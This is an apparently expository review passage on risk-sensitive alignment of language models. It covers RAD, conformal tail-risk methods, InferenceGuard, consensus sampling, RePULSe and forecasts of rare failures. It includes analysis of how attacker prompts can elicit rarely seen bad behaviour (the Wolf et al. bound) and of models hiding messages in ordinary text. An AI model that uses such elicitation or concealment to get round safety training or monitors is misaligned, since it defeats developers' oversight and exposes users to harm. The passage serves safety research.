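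Zhang and colleagues chose nested measures partly because the best policy for a static measure generally depends on the whole history, which is awkward for standard reinforcement learning. This matters less for a language model, which picks each token based on the prompt and all the tokens so far. Nested measures still have the practical advantage that they can be calculated step by step during training, but a limit on them is harder to interpret. A hospital could make sense of a limit on the average harm in the worst 1% of replies, but it would struggle to say what a limit on nested risk permits.

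### Comparing whole distributions of harm

RSA and RA-RLHF both require the developer to pick a measure of risk. Stochastic dominance seems to avoid that choice, because a model whose costs are no higher than another's at any quantile is at least as safe under every spectral risk measure. In March 2026, Chittepu and colleagues used this idea in a training method called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD).

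Full dominance is a strict requirement, so RAD measures how far the trained model improves on the reference policy. With Q_ref(q) and Q_π(q) for the costs of the two models at quantile q, training maximizes reward minus the KL penalty subject to

∫₀¹ w(q) · max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q)) dq ≥ κ

The integral adds up the gaps at quantiles where the trained model has lower costs. The weights w(q) determine which quantiles matter most, and κ is the required improvement. The same weights define a spectral risk measure, so a developer who chooses them is still choosing a risk measure. The table gives some options and the share of the total weight that each puts on the worst 10% of replies.

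| Risk measure | w(q) | Weight on the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 10% |
| Linear | 2q | 19% |
| Power | 3q² | 27% |
| Exponential | 3e^(3q) / (e³ − 1) | 27% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 10 if q ≥ 0.9, otherwise 0 | 100% |

RAD can also use VaR, by concentrating the weight around the 90th percentile, or the Wang measure, which comes from insurance pricing. The weights are required to integrate to one, but the paper's formula for the Wang measure gives weights that integrate to 2.85 at the setting used in the experiments. If training used the formula as printed, the same κ would be much easier to reach.

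Each training round works as follows.

1. The model gives two replies to each prompt. A cost model scores them, and the algorithm computes the quantiles of the scores. It compares these with the quantiles for the reference policy.
2. The algorithm treats the comparison as an optimal transport problem: it looks for the cheapest way to turn one distribution into the other, when moving a unit of probability from cost x to cost y has a price of max(0, y − x). Matching the lowest cost with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on gives the cheapest plan, and its price is the unweighted integral above.
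3. A small entropy term spreads each match over several neighbors, so that the price changes smoothly as the costs change. Sinkhorn's algorithm finds the new plan by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table of matches until their totals fit both distributions.
4. Each reply earns a bonus for every quantile that its cost does not exceed. The bonus for a quantile depends on its weight and on how much lowering that quantile would increase the integral.
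5. A Lagrange multiplier raises the importance of these bonuses when the total improvement is below κ and reduces it when the improvement is above κ.

Step 4 uses an approximation that matters for rare harm. The exact formula for how a quantile responds to training divides by the density of costs at that quantile, but Chittepu and colleagues leave out this division because they don't know the density. In the tail, costs are spread thinly, so the density is small and dividing by it would make the effect large. Without the division, the bonus depends on how a reply's cost ranks among the others rather than on its size. The worst reply in a batch therefore gets about the same treatment whether it is slightly worse than the next one or catastrophic.

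### When the constraint allows more risk

The integral includes only the quantiles that improve. Suppose every reply from the reference policy, model A, has cost 1, and training produces model B, with 98 replies out of 100 at cost 0 and two at cost 50. The 98 replies each improve by 1, so the unweighted integral is 0.98. Model B would therefore satisfy a constraint with κ = 0.9, although 2% of its replies became far worse and the average cost didn't change.

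Weights on the tail do not necessarily solve this.

| Weights | Improvement that RAD counts | Deterioration that it ignores | Change in the risk measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (mean) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Worst 5% (CVaR) | 0.6 | 19.6 | +19 |
| Worst 1% (CVaR) | 0 | 49 | +49 |

Three of the replies in model B's worst 5% are harmless, which is enough to satisfy a constraint with κ = 0.5 even though the CVaR rises from 1 to 20. RAD would reject model B at every positive κ only with the weights on the worst 1%.

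Chittepu and colleagues prove that the trained model's risk equals the reference policy's risk, minus the improvement, plus the deterioration. The constraint therefore guarantees that risk falls by at least κ only if no quantile with positive weight gets worse. They state this condition and say that the deterioration usually approaches zero near the end of training. Their published comparisons report only the difference between improvement and deterioration, so readers cannot check how large the deterioration was. Requiring that difference to be at least κ would guarantee the reduction in risk, and would amount to a direct limit on the spectral risk measure. Requiring the deterioration to be zero would enforce actual dominance.

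Even a corrected constraint would apply only to replies sampled during training. Unlike HC-RLHF, RAD includes no test on held-out prompts, so its guarantee has no stated probability of holding for the finished model.

### RAD against Safe RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, three times with each set of weights. They set κ to 10 and gave Safe RLHF a comparable limit of −10 on average cost, because the reference policy's average was close to zero. They first measured safety with the cost model from training. They then used HarmBench, a collection of prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, and asked GPT-4o mini which of two replies was less harmful.

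| Training | Safe replies, by cost model | Less harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55% | – | – |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% ± 5 | 38% | 40% |
| RAD, VaR | 88% ± 10 | 40% | 32% |
| RAD, linear | 94% ± 3 | 34% | 29% |
| RAD, Wang | 96% ± 0 | 25% | 26% |
| RAD, power | 96% ± 1 | 30% | 21% |
| RAD, exponential | 96% ± 1 | 28% | 20% |
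| RAD, CVaR | 97% ± 0 | 29% | 25% |

The CVaR weights gave the highest share of safe replies, at 97%, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. The paper claims that RAD models are consistently safer by this measure, but the equal-weight and VaR versions scored below Safe RLHF.

The results give some evidence that the tail weights worked as intended. The CVaR version had a slightly higher average cost than Safe RLHF, but fewer unsafe replies and a lower average cost over the worst 10%. Greater strictness alone would have lowered the overall average too. The added safety came with a loss of helpfulness in the CVaR, VaR and linear versions, whose replies scored below Safe RLHF's on the reward model. The power, exponential and Wang versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF and had 96% safe replies, which looks like a better trade-off.

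But these figures come from the cost model that RAD trained against, so they could partly reflect over-optimization. The cost model's zero point, which divides safe from unsafe, is also uncertain. Chittepu and colleagues say they trained the model on comparisons alone, which do not fix a zero point, but also that they followed Safe RLHF's procedure, which uses safety labels to set one.

HarmBench is the more independent test, and its results are less decisive. The CVaR version won 29% of comparisons with Safe RLHF, lost 25% and tied the rest, but its win and loss rates each varied by 7 or 8 points between runs. The power weights had the clearest lead, winning 30% and losing 21%, with little variation. The two tests also rank the methods differently. VaR came last according to the cost model but had one of the larger leads on HarmBench. The Wang weights did well according to the cost model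 but showed no gain on HarmBench.

Neither test measures how bad the worst replies are. The share of safe replies counts a mild insult and instructions for a weapon as equal failures, and a pairwise win on HarmBench shows only which reply was less harmful. To test the tail directly, independent graders could score the severity of a large sample of replies and compare the averages over the worst 1% or 10%.

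## From 2025: guarantees added when the model generates

RAD and the other methods in the previous section change a model's weights, and none establishes how likely the finished model is to meet its limit on new prompts. From 2025, researchers developed methods that add guarantees when a model generates a reply, mostly without changing its weights. These methods typically generate several replies, score them and return one that passes a test, so each answer takes more computation.

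### A threshold for the worst replies

Automatic harm scores are easy to produce, but they may not match people's judgments. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) aim to limit the CVaR of harm as people rate it. They use human ratings to choose a threshold λ, and release only replies with an automatic score below λ. The procedure has four steps.

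1. The model writes a set of candidate replies to each of n calibration prompts. People and an automatic scorer both rate every candidate.
2. For each possible λ, the developer records the highest human rating of harm among the candidates that score below λ. If no candidate does, the model declines to answer and the harm is 0. Raising λ only adds candidates, so this rating never falls as λ rises.
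3. For each λ, the developer computes an upper confidence bound on the CVaR:

   U(λ) = (average of the worst share α of ratings) + z · s / (α√n)

Here z is the 1 − δ quantile of the standard normal distribution, and s is the standard deviation of the ratings once every rating below the sample's VaR has been raised to the VaR.
4. The developer starts from the strictest threshold, raises λ, and stops at the last value before U(λ) exceeds the limit.

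Suppose a developer has 100 calibration prompts with human ratings from 0 to 1. The average of the worst 10% must be at most 0.4, and δ is 5%, so z is 1.645. At each threshold in the table, the other 90 ratings are at most 0.1.

| Threshold λ | Ten highest ratings | CVaR in the sample | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | five of 0.2, five of 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | five of 0.2, four of 0.4, one of 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
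| 0.6 | two of 0.2, four of 0.5, four of 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.82 |

The developer chooses λ = 0.2 and claims, with about 95% confidence, that the CVaR of human-rated harm on new prompts is at most 0.4. A threshold of λ = 0.4 also had a sample CVaR below the limit, but ten tail ratings are too few to confirm that it meets the limit on new prompts. With 1,000 prompts and the same proportions, the upper bound on its CVaR would be 0.36, so it would pass.

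This guarantee is only approximate. Chen and colleagues promise finite-sample guarantees in their introduction, but their theorem for this version holds only as the number of prompts grows without limit. They also give two versions that hold for any number of prompts. The simpler one allows the share of ratings below any given level to differ from the sample share by up to √(log(2/δ)/(2n)). For 100 prompts that is 13.6 percentage points, more than the entire 10% tail, so the upper bound is 1, which is uninformative. For λ = 0.2 and the same proportions, a developer would need about 5,250 prompts to bring this bound below 0.4.

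The experiments used 6,000 calibration prompts and 4,000 test prompts, with replies from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Detoxify, a program that scores toxicity, stood in for human raters, and copies of it retrained on skewed data served as the automatic scorer. All three versions of the method kept the CVaR of the worst 50%, 25% and 10% below limits between 0.15 and 0.35. The version in the example came closest to the limits and needed the fewest draws per answer.

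The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the automatic scorer, but a poor scorer leads to a stricter threshold, so the model discards more replies. If a share p of replies to a prompt pass, the model must generate 1/p replies on average to get one that passes, or 100 when only 1% pass.

Chen and colleagues recommend drawing candidates until one passes, but this does not quite match their calibration. Calibration counts a prompt with no passing candidates as a refusal with zero harm, but unlimited drawing would eventually produce an answer to it. A developer can keep the guarantee by drawing at most as many candidates as calibration used and declining to answer if none passes.

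### Training through the threshold

Yeh and colleagues bound CVaR without the normal approximation. They fix a number t in advance and replace each rating L with

t + max(0, L − t)/α

By the minimum formula for CVaR, the average of these values is never below the CVaR, so the developer can apply ordinary conformal risk control to them. In the example with t = 0.1, their average at λ = 0.2 is 0.25. The method then adds one imaginary prompt with the worst possible rating of 1, which converts to a value of 9.1 and raises the average to 0.34. At λ = 0.4, the average including this prompt is 0.41, just over the limit, so the developer again chooses λ = 0.2.

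This bound is valid with 100 prompts, but like other conformal risk control guarantees, it holds only on average over calibration sets. Narrower tails also require more calibration prompts. For the worst 1%, the imaginary prompt counts as 90.1, so at least 299 calibration prompts would be needed even if none of their ratings exceeded 0.1.

A strict threshold can make a model much less useful, so Yeh and colleagues also train the model's weights to account for the threshold. Each training step splits a batch in two, computes the threshold from one half and measures performance on the other. The gradient includes the effect of the model's parameters on the threshold. In many cases, the threshold equals the model's output for one calibration case, so the threshold's gradient is the gradient of that output. After training, a fresh calibration set determines the final threshold.

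In the medical imaging experiments, a standard model that had to miss at most 1% of tumor pixels wrongly flagged up to 80% of healthy ones. Conformal risk training reduced false alarms by 23% to 42% on average, depending on the limit on missed tumor pixels. In the battery storage experiments, it raised profit by 7% to 23% while keeping the CVaR of losses within its limit. The method can't differentiate through a sampled sentence in the same way, but a developer could use it to train the automatic scorer and leave the language model unchanged.

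### Choosing between a helpful and a cautious model

*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) pairs a helpful model with a more cautious "guardian", which can be another model or a human expert. The helpful model scores the available answers, and those within λ of its top score remain as candidates. If only one remains, the system returns it. If several remain, the guardian picks the one it rates safest.

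Suppose the helpful model scores two answers 0.9 and 0.6. With λ = 0.2, the system returns the first answer. With λ = 0.4, the guardian chooses between them. The loss is the guardian's highest score among all answers minus its highest score among the remaining candidates. Calibration picks the smallest λ that keeps the average loss within the limit when the average includes one imaginary case with a loss of 1.

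Overman and Bayati tested this on 3,552 prompts, each with two answers, where annotators had judged the more helpful answer less safe. GPT-4.1 scored helpfulness. The guardian was a rule based on the human labels for severity of harm, from 0 to 3, so it simulated a perfect safety judge.

| Method | Chose the more helpful answer | Severity above the safest answer | Guardian consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
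| Helpful model alone | 52% | 0.68 | 0% |
| Limit of 0.5 | 44% | 0.48 | 36% |
| Limit of 0.3 | 33% | 0.25 | 72% |
| Limit of 0.1 | 21% | 0.08 | 92% |
| Guardian alone | 16% | 0 | 100% |

Average severity stayed within every limit. The system chose the more helpful answer 1 to 4 percentage points more often than a comparable system that consulted the guardian at random. The gain may be small because the helpful model judged poorly, since GPT-4.1 matched the annotators in 52% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The printed formula is for losses of at most 1, although severities can differ by 3. With 500 calibration prompts, correcting this would change the bound by only 0.004.

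The method can also save money. On multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, a small model answered 56% correctly for $0.03 per thousand questions, and a large one answered 83% correctly for $0.62. When allowed a 10-point drop in accuracy, the method answered 77% correctly for $0.41. It needs at most one call to each model per question. All the tests were multiple-choice, and Overman and Bayati say that free text would need specially designed loss functions.

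### Limiting the move away from a trusted model

A developer who has an acceptable model and a newly trained one could also release something in between. In conformal policy control, Prinster and colleagues cap how much more likely the new model π may make any reply than the trusted model π₀:

capped probability of y ∝ min(π(y|x), c · π₀(y|x))

With a small cap c, the method reproduces the trusted model, and with a large one it leaves the new model unchanged. In the ibuprofen example, the trusted model could be the original reference policy, and the new model could be one trained on the faulty reward that scored the dangerous response C at 3.

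| Cap c | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (trusted model) | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| 1 | 44% | 41% | 15% |
| 2 | 44% | 32% | 23% |
| 4 (new model) | 38% | 28% | 34% |

If the developer accepts response C up to 20% of the time, the best of these caps is 1. In practice, the developer has to estimate the rate of harm at each cap from replies the trusted model has already given. The method weights each reply by how much more or less likely the capped model is than the trusted model to give it, and adds a worst-case allowance for the next reply. It raises the cap from the safest value and stops before the estimate exceeds the limit.

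Harm need not rise steadily with the cap, so the usual conformal proof does not apply. Prinster and colleagues prove instead that the expected loss is at most

τ + max(τ, B − τ) · ε

where τ is the limit, B is the largest possible loss, and ε is the average relative change in the cap when one calibration case replaces another. With τ = 0.2, B = 1 and ε = 5%, the bound is 0.24. The theorem also requires a trusted model that already meets the limit, and exact weights for the calibration replies. The exact weights take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations that the theorem does not cover.

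To generate from the capped model, a developer can draw a reply from the trusted model and accept it with probability min(1, π/(cπ₀)). In the example, with a cap of 1, it takes about one and a half draws on average to get an accepted reply. The developer can use the same trusted and new models for users with different limits by changing only the cap.

One of the experiments tested a related method for choosing a threshold, which kept the share of false claims in medical answers within its limits and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives. Another used a language model with 14 million parameters to propose sequences in an artificial version of protein design. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals eventually broke the design rules. Limiting that share to levels above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.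 A 60% failure rate would be far too high if the failures were harmful advice, and none of the experiments applied the cap to a chatbot.

### What the calibration set has to represent

All four conformal methods assume that future cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that only chance determines which cases end up in the calibration set. This assumption fails if, for example, a service calibrated on adults' questions opens to teenagers. With three of the methods, the developer also has to calibrate again after a model update, because the replies change. The fourth, conformal policy control, corrects for the changed replies, but the prompts must still come from the same population as before.

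A limit on CVaR allows for some change in how common each kind of case is, up to a factor of ten in the example with 100 prompts. But the bound could fail if new users judge harm more strictly than the raters did.

### A safety budget for each reply

The conformal methods judge complete answers. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, instead keep track of harm as the model writes. Each reply starts with a safety budget d, and each token can use up part of it. If z is the remaining budget before a token, the next value is

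z′ = (z − cost of the token) / γ

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose the budget is 10, γ is 1, and the text so far has cost 5. A continuation that costs 6 would break the budget, while one that costs 1 would leave 4. The objective gives any reply that exhausts its budget an infinite penalty, so the best policy avoids such replies even if they are very helpful.

Ji and colleagues prove that if the best policy has a finite expected cost, it keeps every reply within the budget "almost surely", meaning that the probability of drawing an over-budget reply through the random choice of tokens is zero. This is stronger than Safe RLHF's limit on average cost, which allows safe replies to make up for harmful ones. The guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, not to whether people would consider the replies safe. If the cost model gives dangerous advice a cost of zero, the policy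 can give that advice every time without breaking the guarantee.

The proof requires costs that are never negative. Safe RLHF's cost model gives safe replies negative scores, so a developer using it would have to raise those scores to zero. The discount also reduces the weight of later harm. With γ = 0.99, harm at the 500th token counts for less than 1% of the same harm at the beginning.

The practical system, InferenceGuard, only approximates the best policy. It samples several continuations at a time, keeps the most promising and repeats. A small network uses the language model's internal state to predict whether each continuation will finish within budget and how helpful it will be. The system replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite one, and it may find no safe continuation among those it samples.

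On test prompts from the Safe RLHF researchers' dataset, InferenceGuard kept 91% of replies within budget when it used Alpaca-7B, the model Safe RLHF started from. The other 9% went over budget, so the working system falls that far short of the theorem's guarantee. With Beaver-7B, which had already had safety training, all replies stayed within budget. If InferenceGuard gave one reply to each of the 3,400 test prompts, the true failure rate could still be about one in 1,100, by the formula for runs without a failure.

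The same kind of cost model guided the search and scored the results, so these rates are weak evidence about harm that the cost model misses. Ji and colleagues leave deliberate attacks on the model to future work. InferenceGuard also must sample and score many continuations for every reply. To train the small network, Ji and colleagues generated five replies to each of 37,400 training prompts.

### When people disagree about the best reply

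A reply can also be risky because people react to it differently. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, choose among candidate replies using the whole spread of satisfaction ratings. For ratings R₁ to R_n of a reply, they compute

V = −(1/γ) · log(average of exp(−γR))

This is the exponential risk measure applied to satisfaction instead of cost, so low ratings count more than high ones. The risk premium is the ordinary average minus V, and it is zero when all raters agree.

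In the earlier example, 80% of people prefer long explanations, 20% prefer short answers, and everyone gives a rating of 1.5 to a summary followed by details.

| Reply | Average rating | V with γ = 1 | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long explanation | 1.60 | 1.18 | 0.42 |
| Short answer | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Summary first | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |

Choosing by average score would give everyone the long explanation. DARC chooses the summary, whose average score is only 0.1 lower. Unlike worst-group training, DARC needs no retraining and no list of groups, but it can only choose among the replies the model generated.

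A developer can also set a maximum risk premium. This option needs care because a reply that everyone finds mediocre has no premium. If the summary were missing and every rater gave a vague reply 0.5, DARC with a maximum of 0.2 would select the vague reply over the long explanation, even though the explanation has the higher V. The maximum is not a firm limit, because DARC ignores it if every candidate exceeds it.

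Zou and colleagues also prove a bound on the true average satisfaction of all K candidates at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, each true average is no lower than the sample average minus a margin, whose main part is proportional to

(standard deviation of ratings) · √(log(K/δ)/n)

When raters disagree about a reply, developers need more ratings before they can trust the average rating. The proof does not specify the constant that scales the penalty, so developers have to set it by testing values on held-out data.

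Because nobody can survey users before answering each prompt, DARC relies on automatic scorers to estimate satisfaction and disagreement, and the bound then needs an extra allowance for their errors. Each answer requires generating K candidates and scoring each one n times, for K · n scores in total. Zou and colleagues report that, on prompts where people disagreed strongly, human ratings were higher on average and less spread out for DARC's choices than for the baseline's.

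### Agreement between several models

Every method so far relies on recognizing harm in a reply, which may be impossible if, for example, a model hides a message in ordinary text. In November 2025, Adam Kalai, Yael Kalai and Or Zamir proposed consensus sampling, which compares how likely several models are to give the same reply and does not inspect its content.

The developer has k models and chooses a number s, hoping that at least s of them are safe. The algorithm picks a model at random and draws a reply y from it. It accepts y with probability

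(average of the s lowest probabilities for y) / (average of all k probabilities for y)

If the algorithm doesn't return the reply y, it tries again, and it abstains after R failed attempts. In each attempt, the chance of returning y is the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it. This can't exceed the average over any s models, including the safest s. Summing over all harmful replies and R attempts shows that the risk is at most R times the average risk of the safest s models, even if nobody knows which models those are.

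Suppose three models answer the ibuprofen question, and one of them learned from misleading data. With s = 2, the algorithm uses the two lowest probabilities for each response.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average of the two lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38% | 56% | 40% | 39% |
| B | 28% | 41% | 59% | 34.5% |
| C | 34% | 3% | 1% | 2% |

One attempt succeeds 75.5% of the time, the sum of the last column. With up to two attempts (R = 2), the algorithm abstains 6% of the time and gives the dangerous response C 2.5% of the time, within the bound of 4%. A randomly chosen model would give C 12.7% of the time. PEPO also used the lowest probability from several models, but it kept drawing until it accepted a response, which rescales those probabilities to sum to one. When the models' likely responses hardly overlap, this rescaling can greatly magnify a small risk, whereas consensus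 sampling abstains.

The overlap between models can shrink quickly as replies get longer. If two models differ on 1% of the probability at each token, their overlap can be as low as 37% on a 100-token reply and below 1% on a 500-token reply. The method would then often abstain unless the models were very similar, and very similar models are more likely to share a fault. The method gives no protection if all the models are unsafe, and risk adds up over repeated use. Each attempt also requires the exact probability of the reply under all k models, which many companies do not provide.

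### Image generators

Image generators can also produce rare bad outputs, whether they are diffusion models or flow models, which likewise start from random noise. In October 2026 researchers proposed a CVaR method for diffusion models that comes with finite-sample guarantees and reduces the problem to choosing one threshold. The formula for CVaR explains how a single number can be enough. If the aim is to maximize the CVaR of the reward minus a KL penalty, the best threshold t maximizes

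t + β · log(average of exp(−max(0, t − r)/(αβ)))

where the average runs over images from the starting model. A developer can score a batch of these images, search for t, and then fine-tune once with −max(0, t − r)/α as the reward. Tail-aware fine-tuning of flow models also splits the work into a threshold search and one ordinary training run, which avoids repeatedly adjusting the threshold as the model changes.

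The search should cover the full range of t because the formula can have several peaks. With the ibuprofen numbers, α = 0.2 and β = 1, its value is 0.90 at t = 1, falls to 0.44 near t = 1.4 and rises to 0.81 at t = 2. An optimizer that started near 2 would settle on the wrong threshold.

A developer could skip the fine-tuning. Drawing an image from the starting model and keeping it with probability exp(−max(0, t − r)/(αβ)) gives exactly the distribution that fine-tuning is meant to produce. In the ibuprofen example, this would keep about 90% of draws. When most outputs fall well below the threshold, most draws are rejected, and fine-tuning takes less compute overall if the developer needs many images.

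The same threshold gives a simple test of the finished model. For any t fixed in advance, the CVaR of the reward is at least t − (1/α) · (average of max(0, t − r)). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality turns the average over n fresh images into a bound with a margin of

(t/α) · √(log(1/δ)/(2n))

With t = 0.5, δ = 5% and 10,000 images, the margin is 0.12 for the worst 5% of images and 0.61 for the worst 1%. Because 0.61 exceeds t, the bound for the worst 1% would be below zero however good the images were.

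## From 2025: reducing and estimating very rare failures

A test on 10,000 images was too small to give a useful bound for the worst 1% of outputs. Developers of widely used models also have to deal with failures as rare as one in a million. By the formula for runs without a failure, a developer needs about three million test replies, none of them harmful, to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a million. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, which even at that rate would mean about 2,500 failures daily. Researchers have tried both to make such failures rarer and to estimate their rate without millions of tests.

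### Training on replies the model rarely gives

Reinforcement learning lowers a reply's probability directly only when the model happens to generate that reply. As training succeeds, harmful replies appear in fewer batches, and progress against them slows. RA-RLHF has the same problem, because it picks the worst replies from those the model generates. In October 2025, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, proposed training a second language model to find bad replies. Their method, RePULSe, aims to sample from the distribution

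σ(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) · exp(−b · r(x, y))

where π is the model in training and a larger b puts more weight on low rewards. In the ibuprofen example, ordinary training with β = 0.5 left the dangerous response C with a probability of 0.5%. With b = 5, C makes up 77% of σ. With b = 1 it makes up only 2.5%, and most of the samples would be good replies.

Each training step has three parts.

1. The main model generates replies, and ordinary reinforcement learning raises their average reward, with a KL penalty.
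2. The second model generates replies to the same prompts. The algorithm weights each one by its probability under σ divided by its probability under the second model, which corrects for the difference between the two. It then lowers the main model's probability of giving the heavily weighted replies.
3. The second model trains to match σ more closely. Zhao and colleagues chose a loss that penalizes it for missing any kind of bad reply, so that it doesn't keep producing the same one.

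The first test of RePULSe used DistilGPT2, a small model, with a single prompt and two-token replies. Replies this short made it possible to calculate the exact probability that the model would produce a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard training reduced that probability quickly at first, but then the decline almost stopped. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

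They then trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. Every method used the same number of sampled replies, so RePULSe made only half as many updates to the main model. It still gave the best trade-off between average reward and the share of very low-reward replies, mainly in the range where such replies were rarest. Zhao and colleagues did not train a CVaR model for comparison, but full RePULSe improved on the nearest equivalent, a version of RePULSe that used the main model's own samples and that they describe as close to RA-RLHF. They reached similar conclusions when they measured CVaR instead of the share of bad replies.

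These tests cannot show whether the method works for failures as rare as one in a million. Each trained version of the larger model gave 10,000 test replies, so even a result with no failures could not rule out a failure rate of about one in 3,300. The tests also used the same reward model as training to classify replies as bad.

Zhao and colleagues expect the second model to learn less when the main model is already well trained, because there are few bad replies to learn from. Developers of the safest models would therefore have the most trouble using the method. They would also have to protect the second model from theft, since its purpose is to produce harmful text.

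### Adversarial training

RePULSe looks for bad replies to given prompts. Adversarial training looks for prompts that lead to bad replies, then trains the model to respond safely to them. In its ideal form, it solves

minimize over π: average over requests x of max over x′ in S(x) of harm(π, x′)

Here harm(π, x′) is the average harm of the model's replies to x′, and S(x) contains the prompts that a determined user might send in place of x. This is distributionally robust optimization with an uncertainty set that can put all the weight on the worst prompt. During Safe RLHF, people searched for such prompts manually by attacking intermediate models. Developers can also train one language model to attack another, or use an optimizer to search for prompts.

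Nobody can compute the maximum, because there are too many possible prompts. A search finds only some bad prompts, and the worst of these gives a lower limit on how badly the model can behave. So a model that resists every attack used in training may still fail against a new one. RePULSe can help with the training step, because its second model can find more bad replies to each prompt an attack discovers. Zhao and colleagues ran an automated attack on their trained models, and RePULSe seemed to reduce the attack's success rate, but they used only ten prompts, so this is weak evidence.

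### When a small probability is enough for an attacker

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that making a behavior rare does not protect against attackers. They describe a model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = w · P₋ + (1 − w) · P₊

P₋ is the badly behaved source, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and w is the weight of P₋ before anyone enters a prompt. Every sentence has a behavior score between −1 and +1. The theorem makes two main assumptions. First, the average score of P₋ is at most some negative number γ after every possible prompt. Second, the two sources remain distinguishable, meaning that when P₋ has written the text so far, the KL divergence between their predictions for the next sentence averages more than D, however long that text is.

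Under these assumptions, for any ε above zero, some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and it needs no more than

(1/D) · (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences. The proof uses Bayes' rule. A prompt that P₋ would be more likely to write than P₊ raises the odds that the bad source will write the next sentence, and on average each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies these odds by about e^D or more.

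Suppose w is one in a million, D is 5 and ε is 0.1. The formula gives 3.5, so four sentences are enough. If training reduced w by another factor of a million, the formula would give 6.3, so seven sentences would be enough. That training would make the behavior a million times rarer for ordinary users whose prompts don't favor either source, but an attacker would need only three more sentences.

Wolf and colleagues prove similar results for common defenses. Sampling n replies and choosing the best-behaved one adds log(n)/D to the length of the prompt an attacker needs. Placing fixed instructions before the user's text adds an amount roughly proportional to the instructions' length. Limiting prompt length could therefore give some protection in theory.

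The theorem shows that, if certain assumptions hold, a prompt can bring out a behavior with nonzero probability, though it is often read as covering every such behavior. For example, if a model produced a harmful sentence one time in a million at random, whatever text came before, no prompt could make that behavior more common. One can write any model as a mixture, but nothing guarantees that the bad part stays bad after every prompt or stays distinguishable from the rest. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, and only a model with fixed weights and no separate filters that block prompts or replies.

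Nobody can extract the two sources from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a copy of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters that they had trained to behave badly. Text from this copy changed the original chat model's behavior after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted. They studied only two behaviors, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, and developers may have trained more heavily against dangerous instructions than against these. In the same tests, D was about five times larger for the chat model than for the model before alignment training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that preference training may make bad behavior rarer but easier to bring out.

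### Forecasting from a small test

Developers also want to know how often an existing model will fail. In February 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere proposed a way to forecast this from a small test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). For each test query, they measure the probability p that the model's reply shows the unwanted behavior. This number carries information even when the model never fails in the test. They convert it to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

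score exceeded by one query in n = c + s · log n

Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, gives a reason to expect a straight line for many distributions. Extending the line gives an estimate of the risk from queries too rare to appear in the test.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. One in 100 has a failure probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. A line through these two points gives the following forecast.

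| Share of queries at least this risky | Probability of failure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

Sampling one reply to each test query would almost certainly show no failures, but according to the forecast, a million users would probably include one whose query fails about 6.5% of the time.

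Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024 and their base models. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% with 900 test queries and 90,000 deployment queries. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

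The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The line depends on only ten queries, so a few unusual ones can change it a lot.

Most of these tests also used a proxy for harm, the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence about each substance. A model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies per query and checked them for keywords. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time. No test covered a deployment more than a thousand times larger than the evaluation.

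### Estimating harm for one prompt

When harm is rare, estimating its probability by sampling replies takes many samples. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that a direct estimate of a sufficiently small probability will almost certainly be zero. Importance sampling avoids this by drawing from another distribution in which the event is common, then correcting for the difference.

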